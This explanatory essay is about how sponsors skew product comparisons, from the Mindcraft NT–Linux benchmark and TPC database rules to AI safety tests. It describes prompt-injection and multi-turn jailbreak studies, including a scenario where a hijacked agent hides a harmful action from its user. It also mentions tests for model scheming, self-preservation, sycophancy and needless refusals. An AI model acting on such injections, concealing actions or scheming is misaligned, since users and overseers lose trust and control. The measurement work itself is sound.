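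Mindcraft set up both systems but did more to tune NT. It assigned each of NT's network cards to its own processor, enlarged the network buffers and adjusted how the web server kept its logs. Linux Weekly News' *A look at the Mindcraft report* listed what Mindcraft had omitted for Linux, including cache settings that had been known to double the speed of Linux file servers under heavy load. It concluded that Mindcraft clearly had an NT expert but lacked Linux expertise. *Microsoft's Muddled OS Test* went too far in saying that Linux had no tuning whatsoever, since Mindcraft's published settings show that it had compiled the Linux web server with custom options and switched off 13 unneeded modules.

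Mindcraft also used a slightly old version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. This version, 2.2.2, had known networking problems with Windows machines. Version 2.2.3 came out on 8 March, two days before testing began, according to Mindcraft's own list of releases. Not using it was understandable, but two more versions had come out by the time Mindcraft published on 13 April, and it could have repeated the test.

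Mindcraft said it had asked for help on Linux discussion groups and had received no relevant response. Salon's *Microsoft's flawed Linux vs. NT shootout* (1999) traced one such request to someone called "Will", who had posted it from a computer with a Microsoft address and hadn't mentioned a comparison with NT. One person replied with detailed advice and asked for more information, but never received it. The post is dated 11 March, the second day of a four-day test, so even a good answer would have arrived late. "Will" told Salon that he was an intermediary for Mindcraft and that an open request would have attracted only insults.

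Microsoft conceded part of the criticism within days. Its Windows platform manager in South Africa told Pienaar that "the NT server was better tuned than the Linux one", but he still expected NT to win a fair test (*Outrage at Microsoft`s independent, yet sponsored NT 4.0/Linux research*, 1999).

Mindcraft ran a second test with tuning advice from leading Linux developers, including Linus Torvalds, who created Linux. Torvalds complained that Mindcraft wouldn't give the developers access to the machine, so they could only guess why Linux was slow. Mindcraft withheld the results of that test and proposed an open rematch, which the trade magazine PC Week hosted in June. Engineers from Red Hat, a company that sells Linux, tuned the Linux side themselves. Baltazar and Chowdhry (1999), in *PC Week Labs' tests show what path Linux must take*, reported that Windows NT still won every category.

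| Test | Windows NT | Linux | NT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, March, four processors | 3,771 requests a second | 1,000 | 3.8 times |
| Web pages, June, four processors | 4,166 | 1,842 | 2.3 times |
| Web pages, June, one processor | 1,863 | 1,314 | 1.4 times |
| Files, March, four processors | 286.7 megabits a second | 114.6 | 2.5 times |
| Files, June, four processors, best results | 338.3 | 155.9 | 2.2 times |
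| Files, June, one processor | 165.2 | 108.7 | 1.5 times |

The original test correctly placed NT ahead of Linux but exaggerated NT's lead, at least for web pages. Between March and June, Linux's web result rose by 84% and NT's by about 10%. Newer software and small hardware differences account for some of that change, but better tuning probably explains much of it.

Mindcraft's president claimed complete vindication. Weiner (1999) pointed out in *Open Benchmark* that Mindcraft and Red Hat got practically identical results when each tuned the same Linux software. But for that part of the rematch, Mindcraft used the settings from its second test, which already included the Linux developers' advice, so the match vindicates the second test. By Weiner's figures, Red Hat's best web result, with newer software, was only 14% above Mindcraft's result in the rematch. Mindcraft must therefore have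 reached about 1,600 requests a second with the developers' advice, compared with 1,000 without it.

The rematch also showed that the bottleneck was in Linux's own networking code, which couldn't spread its work across several processors. Many critics had blamed the choice of web server software, but a commercial alternative reached its limit at almost the same point.

The choice of machine strongly affected the result. According to Mindcraft's *Open Benchmark Frequently Asked Questions*, Microsoft had hired the firm specifically to repeat an earlier magazine test on a large, "enterprise-class" server. Expert tuning and newer software cut NT's lead on web pages from 3.8 to 2.3 times. Moving from four processors to one cut it from 2.3 to 1.4, a proportionally similar drop. Large companies did use four-processor servers, and Mindcraft disclosed the hardware, so the choice was legitimate. But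 a small business reading the headline would have badly overestimated how much it would gain from NT.

The Linux developers did benefit from losing. Salon's *Mindcraft* (1999) reported that Torvalds said in June they had already made some of the necessary improvements, and that Linux programmers had never had much reason to optimise for benchmarks before.

### Good reasons to use a stand-in

Sometimes a tester can't test the real product because the rival hasn't released it yet, sells it only to selected customers, or bans safety testing in its terms of service. A licence may also contain a DeWitt clause, which forbids customers to publish benchmark results without the vendor's consent. The tester then has to hide the rival's name or leave the rival out of the comparison.

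Rivals can help cause a disputed comparison. In 2002 the main benchmark for Java application servers included Java code, so Microsoft couldn't run it on .NET. Dyck thought Java's vendors had partly brought the Pet Store dispute on themselves, because Microsoft had little choice but to use another application.

A tester may also want to isolate one component, which the shared browser made possible in the Codex test. But it is a mistake for a headline to present a test of individual components as a comparison of whole products.

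A sponsor with a good reason to use a stand-in can still reduce the risk of misrepresenting the rival. It can publish the stand-in's code and let the rival's maker correct it before the results come out. If the real product has a published score on a public test, the sponsor can run the stand-in on the same test. A stand-in that scores 60% where the real product scores 80% is clearly too weak, while one that matches is at least plausible. Matching scores on ordinary tasks wouldn't prove that the safeguards match, so a cautious sponsor would use a safety test for this check.

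### People as the comparator

Some comparisons measure a product against people doing the same job. The choice of people and the conditions they work under can also affect the result, because people differ in skill, attention and how much they have at stake.

Anthropic used such a baseline in its study of 1,053 paid testers, whom a research firm recruited for what looked like ordinary coding work. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of these commands, the testers stopped 143 (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Having a person check as well would have stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

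These testers had little to lose, because they worked in a test environment and not on their own projects. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, which may have made them more careful, but they did not know it concerned dangerous commands. A developer responsible for a live customer database would probably look harder at a command that deletes it. The figure for such developers may therefore be well above 13.6%, but it would have to be more than six times as high to match auto mode.

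Session length also changes the baseline. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Auto mode would have blocked a larger share than the testers in a study of either short or long sessions, but the testers' rate would have been about a third as high in the long ones.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026, in which users did have something at stake. It had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged for harm. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment in one respect, because users chose their own mode and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages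 also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurred in each mode overall.

Without auto mode, many users wouldn't review actions carefully anyway. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Compared with no review at all, auto mode's advantage is probably larger than it was in the experiment. A company that requires a security engineer to approve each risky command would need a study that uses security engineers as the baseline.

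Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compares its crash rates with those of human drivers, and the result again depends on which drivers the baseline represents. An average over all drivers includes drunk, exhausted and newly licensed ones, as well as people in old cars without automatic braking. That average suits a city that wants to know whether replacing ordinary traffic would reduce injuries. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a professional taxi driver needs a stricter baseline, made up of sober, experienced drivers in recent cars on the same streets. A baseline taken from police records, however, makes human drivers look safer than they are, because many minor collisions go unreported.

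## How does the choice of threats and scoring shape the result?

A sponsor that tests the right version of a rival's system with the right settings still has to choose the attacks and decide how to count them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that comparisons of attack success rates often fail to support the conclusions people draw from them. All six authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI products, but they criticise a practice rather than a rival.

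An attack success rate is like the survival rate in a drug trial. If one drug's rate covers two years and another's covers three, the comparison is unfair however many patients take part. An attack success rate likewise depends on the attacker's mix of goals, the conditions the attacker works under and the definition of success. If these differ between two products, a larger sample makes each rate more precise but doesn't make the rates comparable.

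### Threat categories and their weights

Suppose a tester tries to hijack two products with prompt injections and also tries to make them leak confidential data. Product A fails 2% of the injection tests and 10% of the leak tests, while Product B fails 6% and 4%. Each product does better in one category, so the overall winner depends on how much each category counts.

| Weight on injection and leaks | Product A | Product B | Safer product |
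|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6% | 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6% | A |
| 50% and 50% | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.0% | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5.0% | B |
| 20% and 80% | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.4% | 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4% | B |

The products tie when injection has a weight of 60%. A wins at higher weights and B wins at lower ones, even though the test data are the same.

A sponsor can weight some threats more heavily than others without announcing any weights. If it runs 800 injection tests and 200 leak tests and publishes one overall failure rate, injection makes up 80% of the score and leaks make up 20%. Leaving a category out gives it a weight of zero. A sponsor can also influence the mix by supplying test cases, as antivirus vendors have done with malware samples.

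No single set of weights is right for every buyer. An assistant that reads email from strangers is exposed to many more injection attempts than one that works only on a company's own files, while a hospital may care most about leaks. Publishing the rate for each category lets buyers apply their own weights. It also shows whether the weights can change the ranking, since a product that does better in every category ranks higher under any weights.

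### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed list gives every product the same attacks, which makes a test easy to repeat. But someone has to collect those attacks, usually by trying them on particular models, and the choice of models affects the result. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much. It reports on a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In one scenario, participants had to use a marketing email to make an assistant mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read.

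Contestants could adapt their attacks after seeing how the model responded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers then selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them as a fixed list. Opus 4.5 was still the hardest to hijack, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding, but Gemini was no longer the easiest. Attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini, compared with 53% against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and 51% against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier.

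Results varied much more with the model an attack came from. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded at least half the time when the organisers repeated them on Opus, and between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. A tester who used only the Qwen attacks would have reported that Opus was immune. At least one rival would have scored slightly better than Opus if the tester had used only the Opus attacks. That difference could be due to chance, with only 44 attacks, but Opus's large lead would have disappeared.

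A sponsor can improve its score by collecting attacks from a weak model or from its rival. The effect is harder to predict when the attacks come from an older version of the sponsor's own product, as with the 72 scenarios in the Codex test.

Adaptive attacks avoid the problem because the attacker looks for each product's own weaknesses. But the result then depends on how hard the attacker tries, and a sponsor's tester may try harder against the rival. Gray Swan reduced this risk by hiding the models' names from contestants. Most models attracted between 130 and 160 attackers, though a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results.

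The competition also had sponsors with a stake in the results. Britain's AI Security Institute and several AI companies paid for it. Dziemian and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta as collaborators on the scenarios but not Google, whose model came last. Helping to design a test could give a company some idea of what to prepare for, although it evidently didn't help Amazon much.

### Attempts and turns

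Attackers can try again, and a product's score depends on how many tries the tester allows. If an attack works with probability p on each independent try, the chance that it works at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 2%, the chance over 50 tries is 64%. A sponsor could accurately report 2% for its own product and 64% for an equally safe rival, and a reader who missed the difference in method would think the rival was far less safe. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that the meaning of "attack success rate" varies between studies and even within them.

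Giving both products the same number of tries removes that trick, but the number can still determine which looks safer. For example, one product might always comply with 10% of harmful requests and never with the others, while a second complies with any request 8% of the time. With one try per request, the second looks safer, failing on 8% of requests rather than 10%. With ten tries, the first still fails on 10%, but the second fails on 57%. Similarly, only 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded in the Gray Swan competition, but at least one attack worked in 13 of the 37 scenarios.

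An attacker can also respond to a refusal by rephrasing the request or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. Conley and Chang (2026) describe tests of 15 closed models in *Proprietary Problems*. For Cisco, a networking and security company, they tested each model with 2,006 single prompts. They also ran a total of 6,986 attacks across all the models in which the attacker could adapt over several turns.

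| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.64% | 16.20% |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Amazon's Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

GPT-5.4 beat Opus 4.6 on single prompts but lost to it over several turns. OpenAI could have accurately advertised the first result and Anthropic the second, both citing the same report.

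The reversal is less certain than it looks. On single prompts, the percentages correspond to 55 successful attacks on GPT-5.4 and 73 on Opus 4.6. If the two models were equally safe, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. The multi-turn gap is too large to be due to chance if the roughly 466 attacks per model were independent. Like the repeated runs in the Codex test, they may not have been, because they came from fewer than 100 conversations per model. The cautious reading is that the models were about equally safe on single prompts and that Opus 4.6 was probably safer in longer conversations.

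Gemini 3 Pro looked much safer than Nova 2 Lite on single prompts, but multi-turn attacks succeeded against it about nine times as often, a contrast far too large to be chance. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of all 15 models.

An attacker with several turns can always begin with the single prompt that works best, so extra turns can't make it harder to get an answer to the same request. Nova's rate probably fell with more turns because the two parts of the test used different requests and techniques. The differences between the columns therefore reflect the choice of attacks as well as the number of turns.

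Turning reasoning on or off mattered almost as much as the choice of model. The multi-turn rate for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was 88.30% with reasoning off and 43.47% with it on. A tester who wanted Grok to look bad could simply have tested it with reasoning off.

Cisco sells AI Defense, a set of tools for testing AI systems and blocking attacks on them, and hosts its public ranking of models on the product's site. In slides for its 2026 conference, Cisco (2026) presented an earlier report on attacks alongside its open-source security scanners. Like any seller of such protection, Cisco benefits when every model looks weak, and the report concludes that no model is safe enough by itself.

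Some of the report's design choices push the failure rates up. Conley and Chang explain that many of the prompts were already known to succeed often, and that they tested models without the filters a finished product would have. They also relied on success labels from Cisco's existing data without rechecking them. They warn against treating the rates as estimates of real-world harm or reading much into small differences in rank.

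None of this gives Cisco an obvious reason to favour Anthropic over OpenAI. Cisco says in its guidance on AI attacks that it has worked with both, collaborating with Anthropic on one restricted model and getting access to another from OpenAI. The ranking of the models is therefore more trustworthy than the rates, at least where the gaps are large.

### What counts as a success

A tester also has to define a successful attack, and a precise definition isn't necessarily useful. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting any answer that contains the word "hibiscus" as a success. Anyone could measure this perfectly, but it has nothing to do with safety.

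The Gray Swan competition defined a successful attack strictly. In most scenarios, the agent had to take the harmful action and give no sign of it in its final message to the user. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the message from 0 to 10 against criteria such as concealment.

This requirement lowered some models' rates more than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and 53% of those also passed the second check, on the message, for a final rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of harmful actions passed the second check, so its final rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Under the official definition, Gemini was hijacked 17 times as often as Opus, but counting every harmful action would reduce that to about eight times. These figures are rough because nine of the 41 scenarios used only one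 of the two checks.

Either definition can be reasonable. A user who learns that an agent has wrongly marked an email as read can fix the problem, so concealment makes that attack much worse. If the agent has sent a password to a thief, telling the user afterwards helps less. A sponsor whose product tends to report its actions to the user would gain from the stricter definition.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

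In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. Each company therefore chose the threats and the scoring for half of the exercise.

OpenAI (2025) tested whether models followed a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, whether they resisted jailbreaks, how often they invented facts, and whether they schemed, for example by falsely claiming to have finished an impossible task. Anthropic tested quite different areas, including sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily), whistleblowing, self-preservation and helping people to cause harm, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

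OpenAI and Anthropic each published results that favoured the other. In OpenAI's tests, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were slightly better than OpenAI's o3 at following a developer's instructions over a user's. In its own tests, summarised in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Anthropic found that o3 behaved better overall than Opus 4, but that the Claude models were far less likely than GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini to help with requests such as planning a terrorist attack. The results that favour a competitor are the most convincing, because the tester had no reason to exaggerate them.

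OpenAI's jailbreak test asked 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations each. An automatic grader scored o3 and o4-mini slightly higher than the Claude models. OpenAI staff read through the errors and concluded that the grader had caused most of that gap. It often wrongly marked careful redirections as compliance, which affected every model but was more common with Claude.

In one case, a landlord wanted help hiding discrimination from prospective tenants. Sonnet 4 refused, and the grader marked this as a success. Opus 4 listed lawful ways to screen tenants, such as credit and references, and told the landlord to apply them equally, which the grader marked as a failure.

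A small grading error can make equally safe products look very different. Suppose two products each comply with 5% of harmful requests, and the grader recognises every blunt refusal but mistakes 6% of redirections for compliance. A product whose refusals are all blunt scores 5%, while one whose refusals are all redirections scores 5% + 0.06 × 95%, or 10.7%. More tests won't fix this, because the grader repeats the same mistake. Someone has to read a sample of answers from each product, as OpenAI did.

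Anthropic's half had a similar weakness, since it relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the results, and a model may prefer answers that resemble its own. Anthropic acknowledged this possible bias. It still found that o3 did better than Opus 4, which suggests that any bias wasn't strong enough to decide that comparison.

Whether to count needless refusals is another scoring choice, and a test that ignores them gives a perfect score to a product that refuses everything. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, which didn't allow web browsing, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. They made few errors as a result, but on questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as they did.

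On another set of factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers, so their ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions and refuses the rest, another answers 90, and each gets half of its answers right. If a wrong answer loses half a point, the model that answers more wins, with 22.5 points to 7.5. If it loses two points, the model that refuses more wins, with −15 points to −45. A hospital might well want the harsher penalty, but a pub quiz player would not.

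Anthropic's tests gave the opposite impression of which company's models refuse too much. In its extreme scenarios, o3 refused needlessly about 4% of the time and Sonnet 4 less than 1%. The two results are compatible, because declining to guess a birth date is different from refusing an unusual but legitimate request. But someone who read only one company's report would have blamed the wrong company for at least one kind of refusal.

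Neither company presented the results as a ranking. OpenAI said it was "not aiming for exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", because each company had better access to its own models and knew them better. OpenAI's testers had also developed many of their attacks against OpenAI's own models. People had found the prompts for one of the instruction tests by attacking particular models, so OpenAI said it expected Claude to do well when given the same prompts. OpenAI had also developed most of its scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models, but it found almost no difference between the two companies' models in those scenarios.

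Treating the models equally also made the test less representative of the product that OpenAI's customers use. OpenAI's models accept a separate developer message, which ranks above the user's instructions. Adding one raised o3's score above 0.98 in a test where the model had to act as a maths tutor and not give away answers. Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI based the comparison on results without developer messages.

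Anthropic had similar reasons for caution. Its test harness didn't follow OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage, and some tests needed a feature that OpenAI doesn't offer to outsiders. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that designing such scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom". A sponsor could use that freedom to get the result it wants.

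### Comparing models without a benchmark

Some buyers have no safety test for their language or sector. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) considers a Norwegian public agency that has to choose between models. The agency has no test conversations that experts have labelled as safe or unsafe, so it can't check its scores against correct answers. The paper proposes checking the measuring tool itself instead.

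Their tool, SimpleAudit, gives three separate roles to language models. An auditor plays the user and probes for weaknesses, the target responds, and a judge grades the conversation from 0 for the most severe failure to 4 for the safest outcome. If s_i is the grade in scenario i and there are N scenarios, the overall score out of 100 is:

Score = 100 × (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_N) / (4N)

SimpleAudit also reports a critical rate, the share of scenarios graded 0, because a good average can hide a few severe failures. For example, a model that gets five grades of 4 and five of 2 across ten scenarios scores 75. A model that gets seven grades of 4, one of 2 and two of 0 also scores 75, despite failing severely twice.

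The tool has to pass three checks before anyone relies on its comparisons:

- It must tell a safe model from an unsafe one. The authors compared ordinary models with copies of the same models whose tendency to refuse had been removed. If they picked one run of each at random, the ordinary model had the higher score at least 89% of the time.
- Scores must depend mainly on the target. Differences between targets explained about 52% of the variation in scores after allowing for the other factors, compared with 28% for the auditor and 25% for the judge. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%.
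- Repeated runs must agree. For the ordinary models, a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the ten-run average, and an average of nine runs was only 0.9 points away.

The choice of judge and auditor still mattered a great deal. Measured against the strongest model's verdicts, the smallest judge marked 44% of severe failures as minor or as passes, while the two larger local judges missed about 10%. A judge that is too harsh or too lenient with every model does limited damage to a comparison, because much of the error cancels when the tester subtracts one model's score from another's.

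Errors caused by the auditor don't cancel out in the same way. A weak auditor pushes the models too little to expose their flaws. A very strong one makes even the safer models fail so often that the differences between models disappear. A sponsor with the less safe product could exploit either effect to make it look as safe as its competitor. Gautam and colleagues want testers to name the auditor they used, so that others can repeat the test with a different one.

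They then compared two families of models, Borealis and Google's Gemma 3, in 36 Norwegian scenarios. Borealis had the higher average score at all four sizes, though its lead at the smallest size could have been due to chance. At the largest size it led by 6 points, and its critical failure rate was 15.3%, compared with 22.8% for Gemma. But in the language category, Borealis had more critical failures than Gemma at three of the four sizes, by 2.5 to 3.8 percentage points. An agency that cared most about severe language failures could reasonably choose Gemma. It might also reject both, since even the largest Borealis model scored only 43.7 out of 100.

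The three checks have limits. Removing a model's refusals creates a large difference in safety, so a tool that detects it may still miss the smaller differences between two commercial products. The main checks used only eight scenarios. A tool can also pass all three checks while testing the wrong threats, so Gautam and colleagues leave it to experts in each field to decide whether the scenarios are suitable.

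The SimpleAudit paper argues that a tool used for purchasing decisions is more credible if no competing vendor controls it. Repeating a test with a stronger auditor is a real check only if the vendor can't also control the testing tool. SimpleAudit is open source and can run entirely on a buyer's computers, so the buyer doesn't have to send its data or test cases to a vendor.

SimpleAudit's developers applied the same checks to Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, and Petri passed, so a vendor's tool can measure safety competently. They objected that Petri lets users choose which of its 38 scoring dimensions to use and how to combine them. That flexibility helps researchers look for unexpected behaviour, but it also lets a sponsor look at the results and then choose the combination that favours its product. SimpleAudit fixes the scenarios and the scoring rule for each comparison,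 though a sponsor that wrote its own scenarios could still favour its product. The developers also have a stake in this argument because they built SimpleAudit as the alternative.

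## How did database vendors come to accept common benchmark rules?

Database vendors accepted common rules after several years of advertising speeds that few people believed. In the mid-1980s each vendor ran its own version of the same test, so buyers couldn't tell whether a high score came from a fast product or an easy test. In 1988 eight companies formed the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) to write shared tests and police the results. The council wrote most of its rules in response to particular abuses.

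### The Wisconsin benchmark and the DeWitt clause

In the early 1980s, David DeWitt and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin wanted to measure the speed of DIRECT, an experimental database machine they had built. No standard test existed, so they wrote one. *Benchmarking Database Systems* (Bitton, DeWitt and Turbyfill, 1983) used their test to compare DIRECT with Oracle, two versions of the INGRES database, and a commercial database machine, the IDM 500.

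DeWitt later wrote in *The Wisconsin Benchmark* that Oracle was typically five times slower than INGRES and the IDM 500 at picking out records. One query that matched records across two tables took Oracle and the IDM 500 more than five hours, because they compared every record in one table with every record in the other. The commercial version of INGRES sorted the tables first and finished in about two minutes. When the tables had indexes, all the systems performed similarly.

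The testers had their own product in the comparison, but they reported that it was significantly slower than the others at selecting records. They also disclosed that they had meant to give Oracle a megabyte of memory for holding data, but cut this to about 50 kilobytes because Oracle wouldn't run reliably with that much. To see whether this mattered, they ran commercial INGRES with 800 kilobytes and again with 40, and found virtually no difference. This suggests the cut didn't hurt Oracle much, though Oracle might have made better use of the extra memory than INGRES did.

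Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, telephoned DeWitt's department head and said, "You have to fire this guy," DeWitt recalled in *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002). The university kept him. Oracle then added the first DeWitt clause to its licence, banning unapproved benchmark results, and most of its competitors copied it, though IBM did not. Microsoft, Oracle and Sybase all had one in 2003, according to *The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause* (Moran, 2003). Vendors rarely wanted the bad publicity of suing, as ITPro Today's *The Truth About the TPC* explained, but anyone who published an unapproved result risked a lawsuit.

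The clauses made published results less independent. Customers and universities could not publish freely, so results had to come from the vendors, as *Not just correct, but correct and fast* (DeWitt and Levine, 2008) pointed out. Vendors had adopted the clauses to stop unfair tests, but the clauses left buyers relying mostly on sponsored tests.

DeWitt came to think the Wisconsin benchmark mattered mainly because it named products, which forced vendors to respond. To avoid another fight, his group covered only one system in each of its next benchmarks, which were for databases with many simultaneous users. Vendors ignored these benchmarks, and he called the caution a mistake.

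### DebitCredit and its loose versions

Jim Gray, an engineer at the computer maker Tandem, thought the Wisconsin test measured the wrong kind of work. In a review of *Benchmarking Database Systems*, Gray (1999) recalled that DeWitt's group was scanning and matching whole tables while he worked on tiny transactions in enormous databases. In 1985 he proposed the DebitCredit test, which imitates a bank. For each deposit or withdrawal, the system reads a message from a teller's terminal, updates the customer's account, adds a line to a history file, updates the teller's and branch's records, and replies. The score is the number of these transactions per second (tps), and 95% of them must finish within a second.

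Gray added a rule that the database had to grow in proportion to the speed a vendor claimed. A vendor claiming 100 transactions per second needed a database of 10 million accounts, and one claiming 1,000 needed 100 million. Without this rule, a vendor could have shrunk the database until it fit in memory, where it would run much faster than from disk.

He also divided the cost of the hardware and software over five years by the speed:

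Cost per tps = five-year cost ÷ transactions per second

The fastest system in his paper ran 400 tps at $40,000 per tps, for a total of $16 million. The next ran 100 tps at $60,000 per tps, or $6 million. The fastest system was four times as fast for about 2.7 times the money. A vendor could raise its speed by simply buying more hardware, but the cost per tps would include the price of that hardware.

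Gray published the paper in the trade magazine *Datamation* on 1 April 1985 under the name "Anon et al." About two dozen people had contributed, and using a pseudonym meant they didn't need approval from five companies' lawyers. He persuaded vendors to supply results by promising not to name their systems, which appeared under labels such as "Lean and Mean" and "Funny". Each vendor knew which system was its own, and DeWitt and Levine thought the vendors' customers probably did too.

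Vendors soon ran DebitCredit without the parts that slowed them down. Many used TP1, a related test from inside IBM that left out the network and the people at the terminals. In *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years*, a history from within the organisation, Shanley (1998) says that this could inflate the scores and that vendors also deleted key requirements from DebitCredit. A Tech Monitor report from the period says that some versions generated the transactions on a separate machine and others on the machine under test, which made the response times unclear. "Transactions per second" had come to mean different things in different tests, as "attack success rate" does in AI tests.

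Tandem, a vendor with an obvious interest in a good score, introduced two of the best safeguards. In 1987 it announced 208 transactions per second in a test it called "Top Gun", published a full report of how it had reached that figure, and had an independent auditor check it. The TPC credits Gray with the ideas for both the report and the audit. An honest vendor loses little by being audited, and its number becomes more believable than a rival's unaudited one.

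Other vendors also had reason to want common rules. Shanley writes that many were deeply frustrated because competitors' flawed claims were ruining everyone's credibility. Omri Serlin, an industry analyst who had been campaigning for a common standard, persuaded eight companies to form the TPC on 10 August 1988.

### How the TPC's rules work

The TPC published its first benchmark, TPC-A, a version of DebitCredit with a detailed specification, in November 1989. The council added rules over the next four years as vendors found new ways to mislead.

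| Rule | When the TPC adopted it | Abuse it answered |
|---|---|---|
| A written specification of what the system must do, on any hardware | 1989 | Vendors dropped requirements and still called the test DebitCredit |
| Price published with the speed | 1989 | Vendors quoted only part of the system's cost |
| A full disclosure report | 1989 | Nobody could see how a vendor had reached its score |
| A board to hear challenges from rivals and the public | 1990–91 | Readers found faults in the reports but had nowhere to take them |
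| Limits on advertising ("fair use") | June 1991 | Vendors made claims that went well beyond their approved results |
| A ban on benchmark specials | September 1993 | A vendor could build a feature just for the test |
| Approval by a certified auditor before publication | September and December 1993 | A correction came only after a false result had done its damage |

A vendor tests its own product and hires a TPC-certified auditor. If the auditor approves, the vendor submits the result and the disclosure report, and rivals can look for mistakes. The Technical Advisory Board investigates any challenge and makes a recommendation, and the full council votes on it. If the council finds a serious breach, it removes the result from the official list.

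Each vendor sets up its own product, so nobody builds or tunes a rival's. This avoids the problem that spoiled the Pet Store and Mindcraft tests. Each company has every reason to get the best from its system, and the specification limits what it can do to achieve that.

The price rule needed detailed conditions because a vendor could invent a discount. The disclosure report for a large Sun server, TPC's *Sun Starfire Enterprise 10000 using Oracle8i* (1999), shows how the council dealt with this. It names the auditor and lists the price of each component. Individually negotiated discounts don't count, and the report invites readers to complain to the TPC if they can't buy at the stated prices.

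The vendor still pays the auditor, which is a conflict of interest. The TPC's certification of auditors reduces it, because an auditor who approves bad results could presumably lose that certification. The disclosure report probably matters more, because it lets rivals check the result. Their engineers know where to look for tricks and gain from finding one, so they may catch a bad result that a lenient auditor approved.

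Vendors also write the rules, and they don't always choose the strictest. TPC-A required only 90% of transactions to finish within two seconds, while DebitCredit had required 95% to finish within one. In August 1990 the council approved a second benchmark, TPC-B, which left out the terminals and network, as TP1 had. Companies that sold servers or database software wanted it because it resembled what they sold. Opponents had warned that it would make systems look faster and cheaper than they were, and that buyers would confuse the two scores because both used tps.

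Advertising was the hardest part to control. Under its fair-use policy, the TPC asks for accuracy, "needful completeness" and care, and it has ordered retractions and fined companies for major violations. Shanley thought these measures had mostly stopped vendors from inventing TPC results, but admitted that journalists and users wanted more done.

A vendor could still pick the part of a test that suited it, even if that part revealed little about performance on a whole workload. In November 1998 Ellison offered $1 million to anyone who could run Microsoft's SQL Server at even 1% of Oracle's speed on a single query from TPC-D, a benchmark for complex business questions. According to ESJ's *A Benchmark Battle Broadens* (1999), IBM then beat Oracle's time on that query with its own database, running on Microsoft's Windows NT.

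### Oracle's discrete transactions

The ban on benchmark specials came out of a dispute over an Oracle feature called discrete transactions. In April 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding the feature solely to inflate its TPC-A scores. IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Digital had also published results that used discrete transactions, because they sold computers that ran Oracle.

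Normally a database makes changes as a transaction proceeds, and keeps enough information to undo them and to protect other users from half-finished work. A discrete transaction postpones all its changes until the end, which lets the database skip much of this record-keeping, but the programmer has to accept tight restrictions. In a forum post, *Re: TPC-A and -B Benchmarks*, Sargent (1993) quotes Oracle's documentation as recommending the feature for transactions that change only a few blocks of data, and each block only once. A bank deposit fits that description, and so does TPC-A. According to Tech Monitor, Standish said the remaining integrity features were just sufficient to run the TPC-A test.

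Oracle replied that it had followed the written rules, which did not mention benchmark specials. Shanley conceded that Oracle had some justification. A forum post from that July, *Re: Oracle threatens to sue Standish over an article* (1993), reported that the one formal challenge to Oracle's results had failed. The poster doubted that anyone could define a special fairly. Rdb, a competing database, also had settings that helped only with heavy volumes of updates, and nobody objected to them. The poster agreed, though, that discrete transactions severely restricted what programmers could do.

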